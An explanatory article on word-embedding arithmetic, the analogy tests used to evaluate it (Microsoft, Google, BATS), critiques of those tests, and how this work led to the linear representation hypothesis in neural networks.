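# Word-vector arithmetic and the linear representation hypothesis

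## Word vectors, directions and the claim in question

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a computer model assigns to a word. Models learn these lists from large amounts of text, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. A more surprising property became widely known in 2013, when *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, described how subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen".

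The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea from words to neural networks in general. Roughly, it holds that a network represents a concept, such as gender or truthfulness, as a direction in the space of numbers it computes with. Park, Choe and Veitch wrote in a 2023 workshop abstract, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, that if the hypothesis is true, researchers might interpret a language model by computing its concept directions, or control the model by intervening along them. Many now try to do both. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis a foundational assumption of such work and traces its early evidence to word-vector arithmetic.

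### Learning embeddings from neighbouring words

Embeddings depend on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is good sautéed with garlic and superb over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts. The idea of a word as a point in space dates from the same decade. In 1957, Osgood and colleagues described each word by three numbers, for pleasantness, emotional intensity and dominance.

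The simplest way to combine the two ideas is to count. Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other, and a table of co-occurrence counts gives every word a vector. In Wikipedia text, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "digital" the counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. A full vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. Newer methods learn much shorter vectors. *Word2Vec* (Church, 2016) gives 300 numbers as typical. Unlike counts, these numbers have no clear meaning individually.

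### Dot products, offsets and directions

Suppose a model uses only two numbers per word and assigns the following vectors, which are invented for illustration.

| Word | Vector | Dot product with (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| man | (3, 1) | −1 |
| king | (5, 2) | −1 |
| woman | (2, 3) | 4 |
| queen | (4, 4) | 4 |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For "man" and "woman" it is 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 9. It is high when both vectors have large values in the same places, so it can measure similarity, but it also grows with the vectors' length. With raw counts this favours frequent words, whose vectors are long because they co-occur with more words.

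Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. "Man" has length √10 and "woman" √13, so their cosine is 9/√130, or about 0.79. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the Wikipedia counts, Jurafsky and Martin obtain a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

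An offset is the difference between two word vectors. Here woman minus man and queen minus king are both (−1, 2), so adding the first offset to "king" gives exactly "queen". With real vectors the sum is only close to "queen", and the answer is the word whose vector is nearest to the sum.

A direction is an offset with its length ignored, so (−1, 2) and (−10, 20) give the same direction. It defines a line through the space along which some property is said to vary. The dot product of a word's vector with a vector along that line measures how far along the line the word lies. In the table, this separates the two female words from the two male ones regardless of royalty, because the royalty offset, king minus man, is (2, 1), which is at right angles to the gender offset, (−1, 2). Both directions run at an angle to the axes, so neither coordinate alone stands for gender or royalty. A trained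 model need not have such tidy geometry, and how closely real models approach it has to be tested by experiment.

### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts have another weakness. "The" occurs near almost everything, so a high count with "the" carries little information about a word. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

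$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1989), Church and Hanks applied this formula to 15 million words of Associated Press text. "Doctors" appeared 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times, and "nurses" followed "doctors" within a five-word window 30 times. If words were placed at random, we would expect about 0.018 joint occurrences (1,105 × 241 / 15,000,000). The real count is roughly 1,700 times higher, which gives a score of 10.7, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. "Doctor" and "with" co-occurred 6 times, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and scored only 0.96.

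Both scores are 2 too high, because a five-word window gives the second word four places to appear. After correction, "doctors" and "nurses" score 8.7, while "doctor" and "with" fall to −1.04, which means they occur together less often than chance would predict.

PMI is mathematically related to word2vec, the software behind the best-known word vectors. Jurafsky and Martin point out that word2vec in effect optimises a function of a table of counts weighted by a variant of PMI, although it never builds the table.

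### How skip-gram scores a pair of words

Word2vec learns word vectors by prediction. Skip-gram, one of its two algorithms, stores two vectors for every word, a target vector and a context vector, which is used when the word appears as a neighbour of the target word. To score "apricot" with "jam", it takes the dot product of the target vector for "apricot" and the context vector for "jam". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced a version with negative sampling, which uses the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ to convert this score into the probability that the pair is a real one from the text. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a dot product of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Training begins with random vectors. For each real pair, the algorithm draws a few random words, such as "Tolstoy"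 or "matrix", and adjusts the vectors slightly so that the real pair scores higher and the random pairs lower. After training, the predictions are no longer needed, and the target vectors, sometimes added to the context vectors, become the embeddings.

The basic form of skip-gram, without negative sampling, assigns a probability to every context word $c$ given a target word $w$:

$$p(c\mid w)=\frac{\exp(c\cdot w)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(c'\cdot w)}$$

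The log-probability is the dot product of two learned vectors, $c\cdot w$, minus a term that is the same for every $c$. Models with this form are called log-bilinear. Skip-gram has no hidden layer between the vectors and the score, which makes it fast to train. An optimised version could train on more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine. The lack of a hidden layer also makes skip-gram far easier to analyse than later networks.

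### How a transformer reaches its prediction

Current language models rely on transformers, networks that put many layers of computation between their first vectors and their prediction. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the rest of the computation using a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear transformation, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers, which bring in information from other positions, alternate with layers that process each position separately. The last step is the unembedding, a matrix with one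 row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is its score as the next token. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and in large models the residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Skip-gram assigns "bank" the same vector in every sentence, whereas a transformer's activation at "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The two kinds of model are similar in one limiting case. A transformer with no layers consists of an embedding followed by an unembedding, and the best it can do is predict each token from the one before it, using a dot product of two learned vectors. Elhage and colleagues note the parallel with early word-embedding models. Anything more that a full transformer can do comes from the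 layers between the embedding and the unembedding, which a theory of skip-gram does not automatically cover.

Researchers mainly use two tools to look for directions in activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as whether a film review is favourable, from activations. A steering vector is a vector added to activations to change what the model does. In the invented example, computing a word's dot product with (−1, 2) corresponds to using a probe, and adding (−1, 2) to "king" corresponds to using a steering vector.

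### The hypothesis as worded in 2022

The wording that most later papers repeat comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a network typically stores "features of the input" in the form of "directions in activation space". They split the idea into two properties. Decomposability means that an activation breaks down into features that people can understand independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

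$$x_1W_1+x_2W_2+\dots$$

With the invented directions, a royalty value of 2 and a female value of 1 give 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (−1, 2) = (3, 4). To recover the royalty value, take the dot product of (3, 4) with (2, 1), which is 10, and divide by that direction's squared length, 5, to get 2. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and the same calculation can then mix in the values of other features.

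Only this last step, from features to activations, has to be linear. Detecting sarcasm may take a great deal of nonlinear computation, but the hypothesis concerns only how the network represents the result. One reason the 2022 paper gives for expecting a linear format is that a typical layer starts with a linear operation, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. The other reason is empirical. The paper lists word-vector arithmetic first among its motivating results and cites work that disputes it.

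The weakest part of the definition is the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three meanings: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. They also acknowledged that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what counts as a feature. When a test fails, a defender of the hypothesis can therefore argue that the test used the wrong features.

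Later authors have narrowed or restated the claim. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated the strong claim that networks represent all features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some features that way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) wrote a network's internal state as a sum of concept vectors and observed that researchers often invoke the hypothesis informally or implicitly. By September 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) called the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

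### A recent name

The name "linear representation hypothesis" spread quickly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) used Google Scholar to count the papers that explicitly use the term, as of December 2025.

| Year | New papers using the term |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 149 |
| 2025 | 447 |

Only three earlier papers turned up, from 1976, 2001 and 2007, and in them the phrase meant other things. The 1976 paper, for instance, was about how people mentally place numbers along a line. Almost three quarters of the papers since 2022 are from 2025. These figures track use of the name rather than the idea, since researchers were already training linear probes on neural networks in the 2010s without appealing to any hypothesis by that name.

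Lee and colleagues classify papers by how they use the hypothesis. Nearly forty use it to justify a linear method, eleven report supporting examples, and six report counterexamples (a paper can fall into more than one category). Lee and colleagues doubt that the hypothesis, as researchers usually state it, is falsifiable. If the claim is only that some features are directions, any feature that isn't one can be set aside as an exception.

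Word2vec also became popular before anyone had established how well it worked. Church, who had helped introduce PMI to the study of word association in 1989, attributed word2vec's popularity to its simplicity, free code and early successes that were "promising, if not convincing", and warned against drawing conclusions from those successes too soon. How much did the word-vector finding justify, and what has the hypothesis that grew out of it since predicted correctly?

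## The 2013 finding and how word arithmetic is done

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed the arithmetic behind "king minus man plus woman" forty years before word2vec, in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, as a theory of how people solve analogies. The theory treats each concept as a point in a space. "A is to B as C is to D" means that the step from A to B has the same length and direction as the step from C to D, so the four points form a parallelogram. The ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" is therefore at C + B − A, and the theory predicts that people will prefer the available answer nearest to that point.

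To test this, the two psychologists used a space that Nancy Henley had built without analogies in mind. She had asked people to rate the difference between each pair of 30 common mammals and computed a three-dimensional map whose distances fitted the ratings. Its axes corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew animals from the map at random to make 30 analogies, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", and offered 35 students four answers at increasing distances from the ideal point. The nearest answer (here "cow") received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

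In another experiment they invented three animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, assigned each a point on the map, and taught students about them only through analogies. The students then rated how different each one was from the 30 real mammals. For the bof, which lay between the elephant and the camel, the ratings correlated at 0.95 with distance on the map. The parallelogram rule therefore predicted human choices well, but the space was made from human judgments and there were only four answers to choose from.

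### Networks that learned from stated relations

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a neural network to learn its own representations. The training data described two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, in 104 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Given a person and a relation, the network had to output the relative. Each person was entered as a single active unit, so the input carried no information about similarities between people. The network then had to re-encode that person using just six units.

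After the network had trained on 100 of the facts, one of the six units separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Hinton had specified none of these features, and the network learned them because they help to predict relatives. It answered all four of the remaining facts correctly in one run and three in another. But it relied on further nonlinear layers to get from a person and a relation to an answer, so nobody could have solved its analogies by adding and subtracting vectors.

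Fourteen years later, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) made that step linear by representing each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the vector for Colin by the matrix for "aunt" gives a new point, and training adjusts all the vectors and matrices so that this point lies closer to the right person's vector than to anyone else's.

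Their simplest example used the digits 0 to 9, with addition wrapping round so that 9 + 3 = 2. One solution places the digits evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and represents "add 3" as a rotation by 108 degrees. This moves the digit 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. After training on 70 of the 90 possible sums, the system found an equivalent arrangement and completed all 90 correctly. A fixed offset could not represent these additions, because adding 1 ten times must lead back to the starting digit, and only the zero vector does that.

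On the family trees, three-dimensional vectors were enough to answer every question correctly with 12 facts held out. In one case, these included both facts that named Colin's aunts. Hinton's earlier network had typically made one or two errors with only four facts held out. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) later applied the method to trees and lists. These results showed that vectors can represent relations linearly when a designer imposes the linear form and trains on statements of the relations, but they gave no reason to expect that form in a model trained for something else.

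### Word vectors from a next-word predictor

The 2013 finding was new because nobody had trained the vectors to represent relations. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) of Microsoft Research took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, a model that reads text one word at a time and predicts the next word. The word2vec paper that made the king and queen example widely known credits their study with the discovery.

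The network carries a memory of the sentence so far in a hidden state $s(t)$, which it updates at each word:

$$s(t)=f\big(U\,w(t)+W\,s(t-1)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the sigmoid function, and $w(t)$ is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and a 0 for every other word. Multiplying $U$ by this list picks out one column of $U$, which is the word's vector, so $U$ works as a lookup table. Training adjusts the entries of $U$ only to improve next-word prediction. Another matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next word.

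Mikolov and colleagues trained a network on 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000. They made word vectors of 80, 320 and 640 numbers, and combined several systems to make vectors of 1,600. The training data provided no information about grammar or meaning beyond the order of the words. Yet the offset from "apples" to "apple" was close to the offset from "cars" to "car", and other pairs with a shared relation also had similar offsets. Unlike skip-gram, this network has a nonlinear hidden layer between the word vectors and the prediction, so the effect was first found in a model that is not log-bilinear.

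### The procedure, with numbers

To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", Mikolov and colleagues:

1. divide the vectors for a, b and c by their lengths, so that each has length 1;
2. compute $y = x_b - x_a + x_c$;
3. return the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $y$.

This is the 1973 parallelogram rule, with cosine in place of distance. Four invented vectors can illustrate it for the question "man is to king as woman is to what?" In each vector, the first number roughly represents royalty, and the second is positive for male words and negative for female ones.

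| Word | Vector | Scaled to length 1 | Cosine with $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.66) | −0.20 |
| man | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.11, 0.99) | −0.81 |
| woman | (0.1, −0.8) | (0.12, −0.99) | 0.92 |
| queen | (0.8, −0.9) | (0.66, −0.75) | 0.98 |

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" is (0.75 − 0.11 + 0.12, 0.66 − 0.99 − 0.99), or (0.76, −1.32). No word has exactly this vector, so the answer is the word with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is "queen".

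"Woman" comes a close second, partly because of the scaling. In the original vectors, woman minus man is (0, −1.7) and queen minus king is (−0.1, −1.7), which are almost the same. After scaling, the two offsets still point within about four degrees of each other, but their lengths are roughly 2.0 and 1.4. Adding the longer offset to "king" therefore overshoots "queen" in the direction of "woman". Without scaling, the sum would be (0.9, −0.9), with a cosine of 0.998 for "queen" and 0.79 for "woman".

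The runner-up here is one of the premise words, the three words given in the question. The formula that Mikolov and colleagues printed covers the whole vocabulary and has no step that excludes the premise words, which became important in later criticism of the test.

### Results on grammar and meaning

The study's main test had 8,000 questions, all about grammatical forms. Mikolov and colleagues took 100 frequent words from each of four groups (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and basic verb forms), matched each with five others from its group, and generated questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" and "see is to saw as return is to what?" For comparison, they applied latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, to the same text. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

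| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent semantic analysis, 80 numbers | 9.2 | 11.1 | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| Latent semantic analysis, 320 | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Latent semantic analysis, 640 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
| Recurrent network, 80 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Recurrent network, 320 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Recurrent network, 640 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
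| Recurrent network, 1,600 (composite) | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

Guessing from a vocabulary this large would succeed far less than 1% of the time, so 39.6% is a strong result, but the arithmetic still failed on about three questions in five. The composite vectors answered most of the verb questions but fewer than a third of the noun questions, even though the relation between singular and plural seems as regular as any in English. Results also depended on vector size. With 80 numbers per word, the recurrent network did no better overall than the best version of latent semantic analysis, and it did worse on nouns than the 80-number version.

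Not every neural network produced the effect, either. On a subset of 6,632 questions, 100-number vectors from Collobert and Weston's method scored 5.0%, while those from Mnih and Hinton's log-bilinear model scored 18.7%, about the same as the 80-number recurrent vectors. The log-bilinear model's training data contained only 37 million words.

To test meaning, Mikolov and colleagues used a public task from the SemEval-2012 competition, whose test portion covers 69 relations. Each relation comes with a few model pairs, such as clothing and shirt, and a system has to rank further pairs by how well they fit. To score dish and bowl, the offset method computes shirt minus clothing plus dish and takes the cosine between the result and the vector for "bowl". The task supplies the fourth word, so the method doesn't need to search the vocabulary. The composite's rankings had an average correlation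 of 0.275 with the reference rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This correlation was weak, but it was higher than the 0.230 reached by the best earlier system and the 0.149 reached by latent semantic analysis.

The paper uses king and queen as an illustration, but its 8,000 questions all concern inflections. The example still drew the most attention, not all of it friendly. In an interview with the Signal Processing Society, Mikolov later recalled "lots of disbelief at first".

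### Word2vec and the 19,544 questions

Mikolov then moved to Google. In the first word2vec paper, he and his colleagues set out to design models that would preserve linear regularities among words, score as highly as possible on analogies, and train with little computation. They proposed two models without a hidden layer, skip-gram and continuous bag-of-words (CBOW). CBOW averages the vectors of the surrounding words, four on each side in the best version, and predicts the word in the middle.

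Neither model is trained on analogies, but the Google team used analogy scores to compare models, vector sizes and amounts of text. From then on, the effect arose partly because researchers selected for it, which they had not done with the recurrent network's vectors.

The team also wrote a larger test, now usually called the Google analogy set. It has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, in 14 types. The five semantic types are common capital cities, all capital cities, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female pairs such as brother and sister. The nine grammatical types include plurals, past tenses and comparatives. The team listed word pairs for each type by hand and then combined them, so 68 American cities produced about 2,500 questions. Questions linking countries and capitals make up more than half of the semantic part, according to *Google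 analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. This time the team did specify that the search discards the question words.

Accuracy depended heavily on the model, even when all the models were trained on the same 320 million words with 640 numbers per vector. The recurrent network, the kind of model in which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig discovered the effect, answered 9% of the semantic questions and 36% of the grammatical ones correctly. CBOW scored 24% and 64%, and skip-gram 55% and 59%, so only skip-gram got more than half of the semantic questions right. On the 8,000 questions from Microsoft, CBOW scored 61% and the recurrent network 35%. The recurrent network had also taken about eight weeks to train on a single processor.

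More training text raised accuracy more when the vectors were larger. In tests of CBOW on a subset of the questions restricted to common words, accuracy with 50-number vectors rose from 13.4% to 23.2% as the training text grew from 24 million to 783 million words. With 600-number vectors, it rose from 24.0% to 50.4%. The largest skip-gram model, which used 1,000 numbers per word and was trained on 6 billion words of Google News, reached 65.6% on the full set.

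The errors were often near misses. A smaller skip-gram model correctly completed Paris − France + Italy as "Rome". Given the pair Japan and sushi, it answered "bratwurst" for Germany, "tapas" for France and "pizza" for the USA. Given Microsoft and its then chief executive, Ballmer, it answered "Jobs" for Apple but "Yahoo" for Google. The offset from a single example pair is noisy, since the two words differ in more ways than the intended one. When the team averaged the offsets of ten pairs, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points.

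The second word2vec paper, which introduced negative sampling, also described a way to skip many occurrences of very frequent words, which made training faster and improved the vectors. The paper received the NeurIPS Test of Time Award in 2023.

### GloVe reaches 75%

A year later, in *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) of Stanford asked what kind of model should produce the effect. Their method first counts how often each pair of words occurs together across the whole text. It then fits vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus an adjustable constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of their count. Trained on 42 billion tokens of web text, GloVe answered 75.0% of the Google questions correctly.

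| Model | Numbers per vector | Training text | Semantic | Grammatical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3 | 68.9 | 63.7 |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Skip-gram, retrained at Stanford | 300 | 6 billion | 73.0 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| GloVe | 300 | 6 billion | 77.4 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| GloVe | 300 | 42 billion | 81.9 | 69.3 | 75.0 |

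The rise from 65.6% to 75.0% was only partly due to the new method. When Pennington and colleagues trained skip-gram themselves on the same 6 billion tokens as GloVe, GloVe scored 2.6 points higher. With other settings, skip-gram could outscore GloVe. The ACL page lists a 2015 comparison by Levy, Goldberg and Dagan in which skip-gram scored 67.6% and GloVe 56.9%, using 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and a narrow context window.

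Prediction was not necessary either. Pennington and colleagues also compressed the table of co-occurrence counts directly, using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. Vectors from the raw counts scored 7.3%. Taking the square root of each count first raised the score to 42.1%, and taking the logarithm instead raised it to 60.1%, with the same text and number of dimensions.

The source of the text mattered as well as its size. On the grammatical questions, accuracy rose steadily as the collection grew. On the semantic questions, GloVe vectors trained on 1.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia did better than vectors trained on 4.3 billion tokens of news. Pennington and colleagues thought this was probably because many of the questions were about cities and countries, most of which have fairly thorough Wikipedia articles.

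## What the analogy test measured

The analogy test only checks which permitted word lies nearest to the sum. A word can lie nearest for reasons other than the two offsets being parallel, so a correct answer does not prove that they are. From 2014 onwards, several groups of researchers worked out what those reasons were and how much of the score they explained.

Most of these researchers write a question as "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?" and call the expected answer $b^*$. In "man is to woman as king is to what?", $a$ is "man", $a^*$ is "woman", $b$ is "king" and $b^*$ is "queen".

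### Three similarities in place of an offset

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the arithmetic has an equivalent form with no offset in it. When every word vector has length 1, the cosine between a candidate word $x$ and the sum is

$$\cos(x,\;b-a+a^*)=\frac{x\cdot b-x\cdot a+x\cdot a^*}{\lVert b-a+a^*\rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which word wins. Each dot product in the numerator is a cosine, because the vectors have length 1. The winner is therefore the word with the highest value of

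$$\cos(x,b)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,a^*)$$

Levy and Goldberg named this rule 3CosAdd. In the king question, it selects a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". "Queen" would score high if the offsets were parallel, but also if it just happened to lie close to both "king" and "woman".

The rewritten form also explains some wrong answers. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", Levy and Goldberg's vectors gave "Mosul", a large Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq".

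| Term in the sum | Iraq | Mosul |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with Baghdad (added) | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| Cosine with England (added) | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Cosine with London (subtracted) | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| 3CosAdd score | 0.217 | 0.244 |

"Iraq" is more similar to "England" than "Mosul" is, since both are countries, but this adds only 0.018 to its score. "Mosul" gains 0.038 from its greater similarity to "Baghdad", so it scores higher. Because the score is a sum, the kind of similarity with the largest values has the most influence, and here that is geographic similarity.

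To balance the terms, Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying and dividing them, a rule they called 3CosMul:

$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,a^*)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. "Iraq" now scores 0.206 × 0.049 / 0.039 = 0.259, and "Mosul" scores 0.236. This rule depends on the ratios between cosines, and the cosine of "Iraq" with "England" is more than 1.5 times that of "Mosul" with "England".

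The cosines in the table come from sparse count vectors, built without a neural network. Each word's vector has one entry for every combination of a context word and one of the four nearest positions. The entry is the PMI between the word and that context word at that position, or zero if the PMI is negative. Levy and Goldberg compared these vectors with 600-dimensional skip-gram vectors built from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

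| Rule | Vectors | Microsoft questions | Google questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | Skip-gram | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| 3CosAdd | Sparse counts | 29.0 | 45.1 |
| 3CosMul | Skip-gram | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| 3CosMul | Sparse counts | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| PairDirection | Skip-gram | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| PairDirection | Sparse counts | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With 3CosAdd, the neural vectors scored much higher than the sparse ones, but with 3CosMul the sparse vectors nearly matched them on the Microsoft questions and did slightly better on the Google ones. Levy and Goldberg concluded that neural training preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence counts. Sparse vectors also make those patterns readable. For example, the contexts that "woman" and "queen" share include "she", "her" and many women's names.

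PairDirection, the last rule in the table, comes closest to testing parallel offsets alone. It chooses the word for which $b^*-b$ has the highest cosine with $a^*-a$, and ignores how far the word is from $b$. It solved only about 9% of the Microsoft questions and 15% of the Google ones. In Levy and Goldberg's explanation, the rule is likely to answer the king question with a word for something female but not necessarily royal.

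PairDirection outperformed 3CosAdd on the SemEval task, 44.8% to 38.5%, because that task supplies candidates that are already related. Direction therefore carries some information about a relation, but too little to pick one word out of nearly 190,000. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used PairDirection for their 2013 SemEval scores without reporting it, as Levy and Goldberg confirmed by writing to them.

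The errors under 3CosMul are consistent with this. With the skip-gram vectors, "Fresno" was the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states, and 39% of all errors were answers that, like "Fresno", were repeated at least ten times within a relation. With both kinds of vector, errors on verbs were over ten times more likely to be the right verb in the wrong form than the wrong verb in the right form. The answers stayed close to $b$ and often lacked the grammatical change that the offset was supposed to supply.

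### What happens when the premise words can win

The test results depend heavily on the instruction to discard the three premise words. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed it and ran the Google questions on skip-gram vectors. The nearest word to the sum was $b$ (king, in king minus man plus woman) in 93% of cases and $a^*$ (woman) in another 5%.

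Linzen acknowledged that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question. But with that rule built into the test, a correct answer may just be the nearest neighbour of $b$ if the sum stays close to $b$.

Linzen measured this by leaving out parts of the arithmetic. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of $b$ without using $a$ or $a^*$ was correct 70% of the time, because the word most similar to a singular noun is often its plural. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, was correct 45% of the time. Across all 14 relation types, 3CosAdd averaged 60%, the nearest neighbour of $b$ about 24%, and the word closest to $a^*$ plus $b$ about 31%. So the offset did contribute, but how much varied greatly between relations. The shortcuts worked poorly for superlatives such as "worst", so success on those questions is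 better evidence for a consistent offset.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If going from city to state is a fixed step, taking that step backwards should lead from state to city. Accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17%, which is understandable, since a state has many cities. Accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country in that set has one capital. Across relation types, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in how well the nearest-neighbour shortcut worked.

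Why does $b$ win so often? Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the offset is usually too small to move $b$ to another word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, checked the lengths and found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their direction. Write $o_a$ for $a^*-a$ and $o_b$ for $b^*-b$. For vectors of length 1, the expected answer beats $b$ only if

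$$o_a\cdot o_b>1-\cos(b,b^*)$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o_b$, so if the two offsets are equally long, the condition is that their cosine exceeds 0.5, meaning the angle between them is below 60 degrees. Offsets could be far more parallel than chance and still fail it. Linzen's 93% therefore rules out nearly equal offsets for most questions, but not a weaker shared direction.

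### Doctors, nurses and impossible answers

The exclusion of premise words also affected public discussion of bias. The title of Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, comes from an answer that the arithmetic gave with Google's news vectors. Examples like this spread widely as evidence of sexism in embeddings.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual rule against returning premise words makes "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" an impossible result. They changed the code to allow those words and repeated the best-known queries.

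| Question | Premise words excluded | Premise words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to what? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to what? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to what? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The same change reduced 3CosAdd's accuracy on the Google questions from 74% to 21%, and 3CosMul's from 75% to 47%. The word2vec team had stated the exclusion in 2013, but Nissim and colleagues believed few people knew about it, especially outside the field.

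However, Nissim and colleagues' unrestricted results don't show that the vectors are fair. The unrestricted rule repeats a premise word for most questions, whatever the subject, so an answer of "doctor" is about as uninformative as "nurse". They accepted that embeddings encode human biases and cited other methods that detect them, but they objected to using analogies for this purpose.

They also found that small decisions changed the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues used their own formula, which limits how far apart the words in a pair can be. Depending on that limit and the vocabulary size, it completed the doctor question with "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "woman". In a later paper on racial bias, the researchers accidentally ran their query backwards and still reported a stereotyped answer because they looked beyond the top result. A striking example is weak evidence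 when a researcher can choose the question and search down the list of answers.

### Forty relations instead of fourteen

The Google set also flattered the method through its choice of relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced set of 99,200 questions, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. It covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations for each of four types:

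- inflections, such as student and students;
- word formation, such as home and homeless;
- facts about the world, such as Athens and Greece, or dog and bark;
- dictionary relations, such as sofa and couch, or car and engine.

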